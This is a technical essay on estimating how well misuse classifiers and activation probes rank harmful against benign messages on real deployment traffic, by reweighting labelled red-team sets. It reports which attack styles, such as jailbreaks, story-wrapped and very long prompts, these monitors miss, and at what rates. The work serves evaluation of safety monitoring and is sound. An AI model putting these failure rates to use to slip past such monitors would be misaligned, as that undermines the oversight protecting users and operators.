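# Estimating a misuse classifier's AUC on deployment traffic by reweighting labelled safety-evaluation sets

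## What is being estimated, and from which data

A misuse classifier scores each message sent to an AI system, or each conversation with it, for how likely it is to be harmful use. Companies that run large language models use such classifiers to catch people seeking help with, for example, computer intrusion or biological weapons. A high score can block the reply or send the conversation to a slower, more accurate check. Developers test a classifier on labelled messages, many of which they wrote, bought or generated for the purpose. The messages it scores in deployment are different, and almost none of them are labelled. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, is a standard measure of how well a score separates harmful from harmless messages. The problem is to estimate a classifier's AUC on deployment traffic when nearly all the labels are in the test set.

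### Classifiers in use and their test sets

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Each classifier is an activation probe, a small model that takes as input the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The language model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe reduces them to one score, and the system can intervene when the score passes a threshold. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its family of language models.

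The researchers tested the probes on nine collections of prompts, five of which contain attacks. The first has 918 short attack prompts that cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled. The second has 17,108 jailbreaks (prompts reworked to get past safeguards), which the team made by applying known text transformations to the short attacks. The third has 431 prompts in which a language model wrapped an attack in a story. The fourth contains synthetic conversations that begin innocently and escalate, and the fifth contains very long prompts with a harmful request placed among code repositories. The largest benign collection has 33,132 short prompts, including samples of user traffic that the researchers treat as benign. Smaller ones contain harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and long prompts built from ordinary coding requests.

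There are almost nineteen jailbreaks for every plain short attack. That ratio reflects how many transformations the team had available, not how often real users try them. It matters because the probe's performance varies widely between collections. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 2.4% of the jailbreaks, 8.6% of the short attacks, 26% of the escalating conversations and 42% of the attacks wrapped in stories. Pooling the collections in different proportions would therefore change the same probe's overall miss rate.

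Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests its classifiers on attacks from people it recruits to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The researchers compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a language model graded how harmful the replies were. They then ran the full system on a month of production traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Computing that rate requires counting scores above a threshold, not labelling queries, so it does not show how much misuse the traffic contained or how that misuse scored.

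A third example, from the company Reflection AI, mixes the two kinds of data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a cyber-misuse probe on 6,282 traces, which are records of a language model working through a task with tools. About half the traces are deployment data, and the rest come from automated red-teaming and outside vendors. A language-model judge labelled 2,828 of them (45%) as containing something harmful. With the thresholds held fixed, the probe did worse on deployment traces than on synthetic ones. It caught 92.5% of the harmful deployment traces and 97.8% of the harmful synthetic ones, and it wrongly flagged 6.9% of the benign deployment traces and 2.5% of the benign synthetic ones. The same probe had an AUC of 0.962 on a separate benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests, but that figure does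 not give an operator the AUC on its own users' requests.

The classifier can compute a score *s* for any message. The label *y* is 1 if the message counts as misuse under a written policy and 0 if it does not, and a person or a careful automated grader must judge which applies. The labelled set consists of the red-team or benchmark messages that have been labelled this way, and deployment traffic consists of the messages the system receives in service. The misuse rate is the share of traffic with *y* = 1. The covariates *v* are features such as topic, language or length that an analyst can measure in both sets and use to match one to the other.

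### The AUC as a probability about pairs

The classifier flags every message that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of misuse messages it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign messages it flags. As the threshold falls from above the highest score to the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

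The same number has a more direct reading. Draw one misuse message and one benign message at random, with scores *s*₁ and *s*₀. As Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, defines it,

AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

A score that carries no information about the label has an AUC of ½, and one that ranks every misuse message above every benign message has an AUC of 1.

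For example, a classifier might score three misuse messages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four benign messages 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each misuse message with each benign one gives twelve pairs. A pair earns one point if the misuse message scores higher, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise.

| Misuse score | vs 0.7 | vs 0.4 | vs 0.2 | vs 0.1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
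| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The total is 9½ points out of 12, so the AUC is about 0.79. Measuring the area under the curve gives the same answer. The curve's height is 1/3 while the false positive rate runs from 0 to 1/4. It then jumps to 2/3, slopes up to 1 as the false positive rate reaches 1/2 (because of the tie), and stays at 1. The three pieces have areas of 2/24, 5/24 and 12/24, which add up to 19/24, or 0.79.

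The AUC depends only on the distribution of scores among misuse messages and the distribution among benign ones, not on how many messages each class has. Replacing each of the four benign messages with a thousand copies gives 12,000 pairs and 9,500 points, so the AUC is still 0.79. Other measures, such as precision, do change. At a threshold of 0.6, the copying reduces the share of flagged messages that are misuse from two of three to two of 1,002.

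Label enrichment, the practice of building a test set with a far higher share of misuse than traffic has, does not by itself bias the AUC, although it looks like the most obvious defect of the labelled sets. In the set of Alfano and colleagues, 45% of the traces are harmful. If these were a representative sample of the harmful traces in deployment, and the benign traces a representative sample of the benign ones, the AUC would apply to deployment traffic without reweighting.

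The problem is that the mix of messages within each class can differ between the labelled set and traffic. Suppose a classifier ranks misuse above ordinary coding requests 99% of the time and above harmless security questions 80% of the time. If half the benign messages in the labelled set are security questions and the rest are coding requests, the AUC there is 0.895. If only 2% of benign traffic is security questions, the AUC in traffic is 0.986, so the labelled set makes the classifier look worse than it is. If the labelled set were instead full of crude attacks while attackers in traffic disguised theirs, it would make the classifier look better than it is.

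### Stating the target

An AUC therefore belongs to a population, and the population needs a name. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison*, make this argument for medical tests. They treat the AUC as an estimand, the statistician's word for the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, and they ask an analyst to specify whose outcomes the test predicts, which test it is, and under what conditions the reported performance applies. For a misuse classifier the target is

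θ = P(*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ | *y*ᵢ = 1, *y*ⱼ = 0) + ½ P(*s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ | *y*ᵢ = 1, *y*ⱼ = 0),

where *i* and *j* are messages drawn independently from deployment traffic over a stated period, *y* follows a stated policy, and *s* comes from a fixed version of the classifier. Each of these has to be pinned down, because a change in any one of them can move θ.

The period matters because users and their requests change, and the policy matters because it determines which messages belong to which class. For example, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its language model Claude Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. A binary label needs a cutoff somewhere in that list. Penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's systems with permission, is in the high-risk group, and the decision whether to count it as misuse changes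 the AUC even if the messages and scores stay the same. The classifier's blocking decisions can't replace the label, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin.

Fixing the classifier version means fixing everything that enters the score. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the final score is 55% probe score and 45% second-classifier score for exchanges that the probe escalates, and the probe score alone for the rest. Changing those percentages or the escalation rule changes the ranking and therefore θ. Moving the final blocking threshold leaves θ unchanged, because the AUC averages over all thresholds.

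An AUC estimate also needs to state the unit being ranked, because the same classifier can have different AUCs for different units. Alfano and colleagues report a version of the AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance performance is ½. Their probe scores 0.950 on this measure when ranking whole traces and 0.884 when ranking the separate requests and actions within them.

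### Three ways the two populations can differ

The labelled set and the traffic can differ in three basic ways, and the AUC responds differently to each.

**Covariate shift** is a change in how common each kind of message is, *p*(*v*), without a change in how likely each kind is to be misuse, P(*y* = 1 | *v*). For example, a labelled set might hold mostly short prompts while users in service paste in whole code repositories, but a long prompt on a given topic is equally likely to be misuse in both. Tasche calls this "rather benign in principle", because a classifier that has learned the right probabilities can keep using them. Its AUC can still change a great deal. One probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls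 a covariate like prompt length a prediction error modifier, meaning that the model's errors depend on it, so measured performance changes whenever its distribution does.

**Label shift** is a change in the misuse rate, P(*y* = 1), while the distribution of messages within each class (given *y*) stays the same. For example, label shift occurs if a rival service closes and the number of attackers doubles, but the sorts of attackers and their requests don't change. The AUC stays the same, for the reason the copied messages illustrated. Tasche uses this as a test. If the AUC differs between two populations, label shift alone cannot explain how they differ.

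The remaining possibility is **a change in the relation between message and label**, so that P(*y* = 1 | *v*) changes. Either an edit to the policy or events outside it can cause this. Anthropic places a request to find a software vulnerability in the high-risk group if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and in the low-risk group if they could. As competing models improve, the same request moves from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, even though the policy's wording has not changed. Labels from last year are then out of date, and nothing in the labelled messages shows it.

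Unlabelled traffic often isn't enough to tell covariate shift from label shift. A rise in questions about exploits may mean more students (covariate shift), more attackers of the usual sort (label shift), or both.

### The analogy with clinical trials

This problem is well studied in medicine. A trial measures a drug's effect in the patients who enrolled, who may be younger and healthier than the people who will take it. If the effect depends on age, the average effect in the trial differs from the average in the wider population. But if patients of the same age respond alike inside and outside the trial, researchers can estimate the population average by weighting the trial's result at each age by that age's share of the population. Here, labelled messages correspond to the trial's patients, traffic to the wider population, and topic, language and length to age. Liu and colleagues take their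 methods from this medical literature, which is also the source of the weights used to make a labelled set match traffic.

The analogy is looser in one respect, because an average treatment effect is taken over everyone in the target population, while the AUC compares two groups within it, the misuse messages and the benign ones. Nobody knows which traffic messages belong to which group, so the labelled set also has to supply that information, and an error in P(*y* = 1 | *v*) changes the makeup of each group.

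The two statistical papers also differ in which data are missing. In Liu and colleagues' main design, only patients in the study cohort have a test result. In Steingrimsson and colleagues' design, covariates are available for both populations but outcomes only for the source. Misuse classification follows the second pattern, which is an advantage over the first because the operator can compute the score of every message in traffic and lacks only the label.

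### The three conditions

Liu and colleagues give three conditions under which labelled data from one population determine the AUC in another. For misuse classifiers, the conditions are as follows.

1. The *covariate-shift assumption*: messages with the same covariates are equally likely to be misuse in the labelled set and in traffic. P(*y* = 1 | *v*, labelled set) = P(*y* = 1 | *v*, traffic).
2. The *score condition*: among messages with the same covariates and the same label, scores have the same distribution in both sets. *p*(*s* | *v*, *y*, labelled set) = *p*(*s* | *v*, *y*, traffic).
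3. *Overlap*, which statisticians also call positivity: every kind of message found in traffic has some chance of appearing in the labelled set. P(labelled set | *v*) > 0 wherever *p*(*v* | traffic) > 0. The labelled set must also contain both misuse and benign messages.

Given all three, the distribution of scores among misuse messages in traffic follows from quantities an analyst can observe:

*p*(*s* | *y* = 1, traffic) = Σᵥ *p*(*s* | *v*, *y* = 1, labelled set) · P(*y* = 1 | *v*, labelled set) · *p*(*v* | traffic) ÷ Σᵥ P(*y* = 1 | *v*, labelled set) · *p*(*v* | traffic).

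The sum runs over kinds of message. For each kind, the labelled set gives the share that is misuse and the scores the classifier gives that misuse, and the traffic data show how common that kind is. Replacing *y* = 1 with *y* = 0 throughout gives the benign distribution, and the misuse and benign distributions together give θ. The classifier does not have to be good for this to work. Steingrimsson and colleagues likewise observe that, for prediction models in general, the relation between covariates and outcome has to hold in both populations, but the model being tested does not have to capture it.

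Label enrichment can violate the covariate-shift assumption. Suppose that 90% of misuse and 10% of benign messages concern security, both in the labelled set and in traffic, but that misuse makes up half of the labelled set and 1% of traffic. This is pure label shift, so the plain AUC from the labelled set is already right. However, 90% of security messages in the labelled set are misuse, compared with about 8% in traffic. An analyst who assumes these rates are equal and applies the covariate-shift correction will conclude that 19% of traffic is misuse, and that security messages make up 52% of that misuse instead of 90%. If the classifier gives lower scores to misuse on other topics, the corrected AUC will be too low. The correction would have helped if the two sets had differed by covariate shift, so an analyst needs to know how the labelled set was built before using it.

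The score condition gets less attention in work on prediction models because it often holds automatically there. In the design of Steingrimsson and colleagues, the prediction is a function of the covariates, so two cases with the same covariates have the same score. A misuse classifier works from the whole message, or from the activations it produces, while *v* may record only topic, language and length. Two attacks can match on all three and score very differently. The story-wrapped attacks in the Gemini tests have the same sorts of goals as the plain ones, yet the selected probe missed them about five times as often. If disguise is more common in one set than in the other and *v* does not record it, the score condition fails.

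Adding more to *v*, up to a full embedding (a long list of numbers that summarises a message's content), makes the first two conditions more plausible. If *v* determines the score, the second holds automatically. But a more detailed *v* also weakens the overlap, because more kinds of message in traffic have no counterpart in the labelled set. Overlap is the only one of the three conditions that an analyst can examine without labels from traffic, by comparing the covariates of the two sets.

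## The case for reweighting the labelled set

Labels are expensive, but an operator can compute covariates and scores for all its traffic at little cost. Labelling traffic at random is also a slow way to find misuse. If one message in a thousand were misuse, 10,000 labels would turn up about ten misuse messages, whereas a red-team set already has hundreds or thousands. The red-team set has them in the wrong proportions, but supporters of reweighting argue that an analyst can measure the proportions in traffic and correct for the difference.

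Biostatisticians developed the argument for medical prediction models. In *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023) wanted to estimate the AUC of a lung cancer risk model, built on data from a large screening trial, in the general US population. They had covariates for that population from a national health survey but no outcomes, much as a log of unlabelled traffic contains inputs but no labels, so they used the covariates to adjust the AUC.

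For language models, at least part of the mismatch is easy to measure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. The average similarity, measured with sentence embeddings, was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between the benchmark prompts and the real queries. A simpler measure based on word frequencies gave almost the same gap. The benchmarks are made of harmful requests and the chats are mostly ordinary use, so some of the gap reflects the difference between misuse and benign messages, which weakens the evidence of a mismatch. Kaur also stresses that the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

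Kaur also points out that a result on any test set puts no limit on what happens in deployment without an assumption linking the two distributions, since the failures could all lie in a region that the test hardly covers. Reweighting depends on such an assumption too, but its supporters can reply that they state theirs openly, whereas anyone who quotes a benchmark AUC as a guide to deployment assumes, usually without saying so, that the mix of messages makes no difference.

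### From pairs in traffic to weighted pairs in the labelled set

The derivation begins with the target and replaces each quantity that nobody can observe with one that somebody can. Let *h*ᵢⱼ be the points (1, ½ or 0) that messages *i* and *j* earn as a pair. The target θ is the average of *h*ᵢⱼ over pairs from traffic in which *i* is misuse and *j* is benign. Drawing both messages from the whole of traffic and discarding pairs with the wrong labels gives

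θ = E[*h*ᵢⱼ · *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ⱼ) | traffic] ÷ E[*y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ⱼ) | traffic].

The product *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ⱼ) equals 1 when example *i* is misuse and example *j* is benign, and 0 otherwise, so the denominator is the probability that a random pair meets this condition.

The next step splits the numerator by kind of message. If the first message has covariates *v* and the second has covariates *u*, the numerator is

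Σᵥ Σᵤ *p*(*v* | traffic) · *p*(*u* | traffic) · P(*y* = 1 | *v*, traffic) · P(*y* = 0 | *u*, traffic) · *H*(*v*, *u* | traffic),

where *H*(*v*, *u* | traffic) is the average number of points when misuse of kind *v* meets benign messages of kind *u*. The denominator is the same sum without *H*. Unlabelled traffic supplies the first two factors in each term and none of the others.

The labelled set supplies the others, and this is where the conditions enter. The covariate-shift assumption lets the analyst replace P(*y* = 1 | *v*, traffic) and P(*y* = 0 | *u*, traffic) with the rates in the labelled set. The score condition does the same for *H*, because the classifier then scores misuse of kind *v* and benign messages of kind *u* alike in both places. What remains is a sum over the kinds of message in traffic, and the labelled messages come in different proportions. The density-ratio weight

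*w*(*v*) = *p*(*v* | traffic) ÷ *p*(*v* | labelled set)

converts one into the other, since *p*(*v* | traffic) = *w*(*v*) · *p*(*v* | labelled set). Overlap is what makes this division possible. If a kind of message occurs in traffic and never in the labelled set, the ratio has a zero in its denominator, and no weight can stand in for messages that aren't there.

After these substitutions both expectations run over the labelled set, and sample averages can estimate them:

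θ̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*h*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ.

The index *i* runs over the labelled misuse messages, *j* runs over the labelled benign ones, and *w*ᵢ means *w*(*v*ᵢ). The formula weights each pair by the product of its two messages' weights because θ concerns two independent draws. If one kind of misuse is three times as common in traffic as in the labelled set, and one kind of benign message is twice as common, a pair of these messages should count six times. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the ordinary AUC.

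*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity for medical models tested in several studies. In that setting, the score condition holds automatically.

The denominator of θ̂ is the total weight of the misuse messages multiplied by the total weight of the benign ones, so doubling every weight, or only the weights of the misuse messages, leaves the estimate unchanged. Only the relative weights within each class matter. Errors in the overall scale of the weights therefore have no effect, but errors that favour one kind of attack over another can bias the estimate.

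The weights also don't depend on the classifier, so an operator can compare two classifiers' AUCs on the same traffic by scoring the same labelled messages with both and applying the same weights. When the mix of traffic changes, the operator can compute new weights and reuse the old labels, as long as those labels still mean the same thing.

### Weights from a model of where a message came from

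Estimating *p*(*v* | traffic) and *p*(*v* | labelled set) separately and dividing one by the other works poorly once *v* has more than a few features. Steingrimsson and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on transporting prediction models, recommend a detour through classification. The analyst pools the labelled messages with a sample of traffic, ignores the misuse labels, and trains a model to predict from the covariates which of the two sources a message came from. If *r*(*v*) is the predicted probability that it came from traffic, Bayes' rule gives

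*r*(*v*) ÷ (1 − *r*(*v*)) = *w*(*v*) × (number of traffic messages ÷ number of labelled messages).

The odds that a message came from traffic are thus the density ratio multiplied by a constant. The constant depends on how many messages of each sort the analyst pooled, but it cancels in θ̂, which is useful because a red-team set is not a known fraction of any population. Steingrimsson and colleagues worked through this for squared prediction error, and the 2024 paper on meta-analysis uses the same odds to weight pairs.

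The model that predicts each message's source has to produce accurate probabilities, which is harder than telling the two sources apart. A predicted probability of 0.990 becomes a weight of 99, and 0.999 becomes a weight of 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change a message's weight about tenfold. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), which covers importance weighting for ROC curves, warns that the reweighted estimate can perform poorly when the density-ratio model does.

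The choice between weighting by odds, as here, and weighting by inverse probability depends on the target. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* describes a hospital application in which researchers observed the true label for only some patient admissions. They trained a random forest to predict the probability that an admission had a label, and weighted each labelled admission by the inverse of that probability when they estimated the AUC. Their target was all admissions, labelled and unlabelled. The operator's target excludes red-team messages because they were never part of traffic, so odds are the right weights.

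The closest counterpart in the evaluation of AI systems is *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). It estimates the average rating, for helpfulness or safety, that people would give a system's outputs in deployment, when the available ratings come from a different group of raters and a different set of outputs. The method embeds each prompt and reply, reduces the embedding to a few dimensions, and estimates weights from the result and the raters' characteristics. It fits the weights directly, using a loss function designed for the purpose, instead of converting a classifier's probabilities. The paper shows that such weights can be built for text. Because it estimates a mean and tests the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, it doesn't show how well the weights recover an AUC on real traffic.

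Crowdworkers often decline to rate very sensitive content, so the completed ratings under-represent it even within the source data. Guerdan and colleagues correct for this by dividing each weight by the estimated probability that a rater completes the task. The same correction would apply to misuse labels if annotators skipped the most disturbing red-team messages, provided that the measured features explain which ones they skip. Guerdan and colleagues also caution that weighting estimates become highly variable when the completion probabilities are small, a particular danger with text because it has so many dimensions.

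### Weights from averages

Odds weights are supposed to make the labelled set resemble traffic, but fitting the model doesn't guarantee that they will. After weighting, for example, 12% of the labelled set might be in Spanish, compared with 8% of traffic. Analysts usually respond by changing the model, recomputing the weights and checking again. In *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, Hainmueller (2012) instead proposed specifying the averages that must match, then finding weights that match them exactly. He designed the method to make an untreated group resemble a treated one, and borrowed from the long practice of adjusting surveys to census totals.

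Let *g*(*v*) be a list of features, such as indicators for each language and topic together with the length and its square, and let *g̃* be the list of their averages in traffic. Entropy balancing chooses one weight *q*ᵢ for each labelled message so as to

minimise Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

subject to Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*g*(*v*ᵢ) = *g̃*, Σᵢ *q*ᵢ = 1 and *q*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The sums run over the whole labelled set, both misuse and benign. The objective is lowest when all the weights are equal and rises as they become more uneven. Many sets of weights may reproduce the averages, and the method picks the one closest to equal weighting. Very uneven weights make the estimate imprecise because it then depends mostly on a few messages.

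The solution follows from ordinary calculus. Introduce a multiplier for each matched average, collected in a list λ, and one more multiplier μ for the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to *q*ᵢ to zero gives log *q*ᵢ + 1 − λ·*g*(*v*ᵢ) − μ = 0. The logarithm of each weight is therefore linear in the features, and after scaling the weights to sum to 1,

*q*ᵢ = exp{λ·*g*(*v*ᵢ)} ÷ Σₖ exp{λ·*g*(*v*ₖ)}.

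An exponential is always positive, so the condition *q*ᵢ ≥ 0 takes care of itself. Putting this expression into the balance constraint leaves an equation for the multipliers:

Σᵢ exp{λ·*g*(*v*ᵢ)} · (*g*(*v*ᵢ) − *g̃*) = 0.

(Hainmueller gives the multipliers the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the weights.) There is one such equation for each matched average, so matching twenty averages requires solving for twenty unknowns, regardless of the size of the labelled set. Hainmueller shows that solving these equations amounts to minimising a convex function, so if a solution exists it is unique, and a standard algorithm finds it within seconds on moderately large data. The features must not duplicate one another, so if the topic shares add up to 1, the analyst leaves one topic out.

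Sometimes no set of weights can make the labelled set match the traffic. If 5% of traffic is in Portuguese and the labelled set has no Portuguese messages, reweighting can't give Portuguese a 5% share. If the set has one Portuguese message, a solution may exist in which that message carries 5% of the total weight.

The method matches only the statistics the analyst lists. Hainmueller and Xu (2013), in *ebalance*, the guide to a software package for the method, demonstrate it on 185 participants in a job-training programme and 15,992 people from a general survey. Matching on average age brought the survey group's average down from 33.2 years to 25.8, the same as the participants'. The variance of age, which they had not listed, was still 82.5 after weighting, against 51.2 among the participants. Similarly, an analyst who matches average message length can leave the share of very long messages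 wrong. That share is worth listing if the classifier fails mainly on very long messages.

Liu and colleagues bring these weights to the AUC by using *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ in place of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ in the weighted sum over pairs.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a labelled set has six short messages and two long ones. Long messages make up 25% of the set but 50% of traffic.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
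| Misuse | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Benign | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 |

Let *v* be 1 for a long message and 0 for a short one, with *g*(*v*) = *v* and *g̃* = 0.5. Each long message contributes exp(λ) × (1 − 0.5) to the multiplier equation, and each short one contributes 1 × (0 − 0.5). With two long messages and six short ones, the equation is

2 × 0.5 × exp(λ) − 6 × 0.5 = 0,

so exp(λ) = 3 and λ is about 1.10. A long message gets three times the weight of a short one. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 3/12 for each long message and 1/12 for each short message, and the two long messages together now have half the weight, as they should.

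A model that predicts whether a message came from traffic or from the labelled set gives equivalent weights. Suppose the analyst pools the eight labelled messages with 800 from traffic, of which 400 are long. The odds that a message came from traffic are 400 to 2, or 200, for long messages and 400 to 6, or about 67, for short ones. These odds are much larger than the calibration weights, but their ratio is also 3, and only the ratio affects the AUC estimate.

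The four misuse and four benign messages form sixteen pairs. In the table, each short message has a weight of 1 and each long message has a weight of 3.

| Misuse message | Benign message | Pairs | Points | Weight per pair | Total weight | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Short | Long | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Long | Short | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
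| Long | Long | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| All | All | 16 | 14 | | 36 | 24 |

The unweighted AUC is 14/16, or 0.875, and the weighted AUC is 24/36, or about 0.67. The unweighted AUC is higher because the classifier ranks short attacks perfectly but does badly on the long one, and the labelled set has few long messages. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

Pairs involving the single long misuse message carry half the total weight in the table. If that message had scored 0.6 instead of 0.3, the weighted AUC would have been 1. Real labelled sets are larger, but a few examples still carry much of the weight whenever a kind of message is common in traffic and rare in the labelled set.

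The high share of misuse in this labelled set does not harm the AUC estimate if short and long messages are equally likely to be misuse in traffic, as they are here.

### When the two kinds of weight agree

With one binary covariate the two methods had to agree, because two kinds of message allow only one ratio of weights. In general they agree in large samples when the logarithm of the true density ratio is linear in the matched features:

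log *w*(*v*) = *a* + λ·*g*(*v*) for some constants *a* and λ.

Entropy balancing always produces weights of this form. *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) shows that the odds from a logistic regression predicting a message's origin from the same features also have this form. Logistic regression fits the weights by maximising the likelihood of the observed origins, while entropy balancing fits them by making the weighted averages match. If the true density ratio has this form, both sets of weights approach it, up to scale, as the data grow. Otherwise, the two methods generally settle on different weights, neither of which is the density ratio.

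Liu and colleagues state the condition as an assumption that the probability of entering the labelled set is log-linear, π(*v*) = exp{α·*g*(*v*)}. They use this form because they treat the labelled cases as drawn from the target population and weight them by 1/π. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the same exponential weights imply a log-linear model if they represent inverse probabilities and a logistic model if they represent odds. The distinction has little practical effect here because, as Liu and colleagues note, the two models nearly coincide when the labelled set is a tiny fraction of the population.

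Calibration weighting can be computed without a sampling model, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage, but their proof that the weighted AUC approaches the right value assumes the log-linear form. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the choice of features, much as the other method's accuracy depends on the choice of model. Zhao and Percival prove that the estimate can also approach the right value with the wrong weights, as long as the outcome is linear in the matched features. However, their proof is for an average, and an AUC is a ratio of sums over pairs.

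A second example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a labelled set has equal numbers of long coding messages, short coding messages, long messages on other topics and short messages on other topics. In traffic, coding messages tend to be long. There, 40% of messages are long and about coding, 40% are short and about something else, and each of the other two kinds makes up 10%. In both sets, half the messages are about coding and half are long, so an analyst who uses entropy balancing to match only those two shares leaves every weight the same. The correct weights are 1.6 for the two common kinds and 0.4 for the two rare ones. If the classifier's mistakes are concentrated in long coding messages, the weighted AUC will be too high, and the analyst can't detect this from the matched averages. Also matching the share of messages that are both long and about coding gives the correct weights,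 because the three shares determine the proportions of all four kinds.

The analyst can't add every such combination. Ten languages, thirty topics and five length bands give 1,500 combinations, and most labelled sets have few or no messages for many of them. A flexible model of origin, such as a random forest, can pick up combinations that nobody thought to list. This is the main argument for using one when the individual traffic messages are available.

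### Traffic statistics without traffic messages

Calibration weighting can be used even when the individual traffic messages are unavailable, as they often are. Training a model of origin requires the covariates of each message, but entropy balancing requires only *g̃*, a short list of averages, from the traffic. Liu and colleagues developed their version for a similar situation in medicine, where a disease registry may publish the average age and the share of patients at each stage of illness but can't release patient records.

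User messages to an AI system are sensitive, but an outside evaluator with a labelled set could compute the weights and the weighted AUC without seeing any of them. The operator would only need to provide the share of traffic in each language and on each topic, the average message length, and a few combined shares, such as the share of long coding messages. The operator would not need to see the evaluator's attacks either, so the evaluator could keep them out of the classifier's training data. An operator that holds both the traffic and the labelled set has less need for these summary figures, since it can train a model on its own computers to predict which of the two a message came from, and release only the weighted AUC.

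Companies compute aggregates of this sort, such as the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's traffic, but calibration requires knowing the makeup of the traffic. Kaur proposes a reporting template for red-team results that would be a step towards publishing this. One of its entries is the distance between the test prompts and each component of deployment traffic, with ordinary use and deliberate attacks treated separately. Publishing the underlying shares would be more useful, because a distance indicates that two sets differ but not how to reweight one to match the other.

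The shares are usable only if the operator and the evaluator measure them in the same way, so the evaluator should run the operator's topic and language detectors on the labelled set. If the operator's software labels a request to debug a network scanner as "coding" and the evaluator's labels it as "security", the weights will correct for a difference between the two pieces of software. The averages must also cover the same period and use the same unit as the target AUC, because shares of conversations differ from shares of messages when some users write much more than others. They should include blocked messages too, because leaving those out would remove many of the highest-scoring messages from the population the AUC is meant to describe.

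An operator can also supply averages that a disease registry usually could not, describing the distribution of the classifier's own scores, such as the share of traffic above each of several thresholds. Adding the score to the covariates satisfies the score condition, but it makes the covariate-shift assumption more demanding, because a message with a given topic and score must be as likely to be misuse in traffic as in the labelled set. If half the labelled set is misuse, a message scoring 0.7 will usually be far more likely to be misuse there than in traffic. Matching the scores would then give too much weight to low-scoring misuse, and the weighted AUC would be too low.

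## Adding a model of the labels to the weights

The weighted AUC uses traffic only to set how much each labelled message counts, so it doesn't use the classifier's scores on that traffic. To use those scores, an analyst can train a model to predict the missing labels, then compute the AUC on traffic from the predictions alone or combine the predictions with the weights. Combining them is safer because the estimate is then right in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right.

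### Averaging over traffic with predicted labels

The analyst trains a label model on the labelled set to estimate *m*(*v*) = P(*y* = 1 | *v*), the chance that a message with covariates *v* is misuse, and applies it to every message in traffic. For two traffic messages *k* and *l*, the chance that *k* is misuse and *l* is benign is *m*ₖ(1 − *m*ₗ). Putting these chances in place of the unknown labels gives

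θ̂ₘ = Σₖ Σₗ *m*ₖ(1 − *m*ₗ)*h*ₖₗ ÷ Σₖ Σₗ *m*ₖ(1 − *m*ₗ),

where both sums run over traffic and *h*ₖₗ is again the points the pair earns. Each pair enters twice, once in each direction. If the predicted chances are 0.3 and 0.1, the pair counts 0.27 with the first message as the misuse and 0.07 with the second. A million messages form about a trillion pairs, but an analyst who sorts the messages by score and keeps running totals never has to list them.

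Li and colleagues proposed three estimators for their lung cancer risk model: this one, the weighted AUC, and a combination of the two. Steingrimsson and colleagues write out all three in their 2024 paper on meta-analysis.

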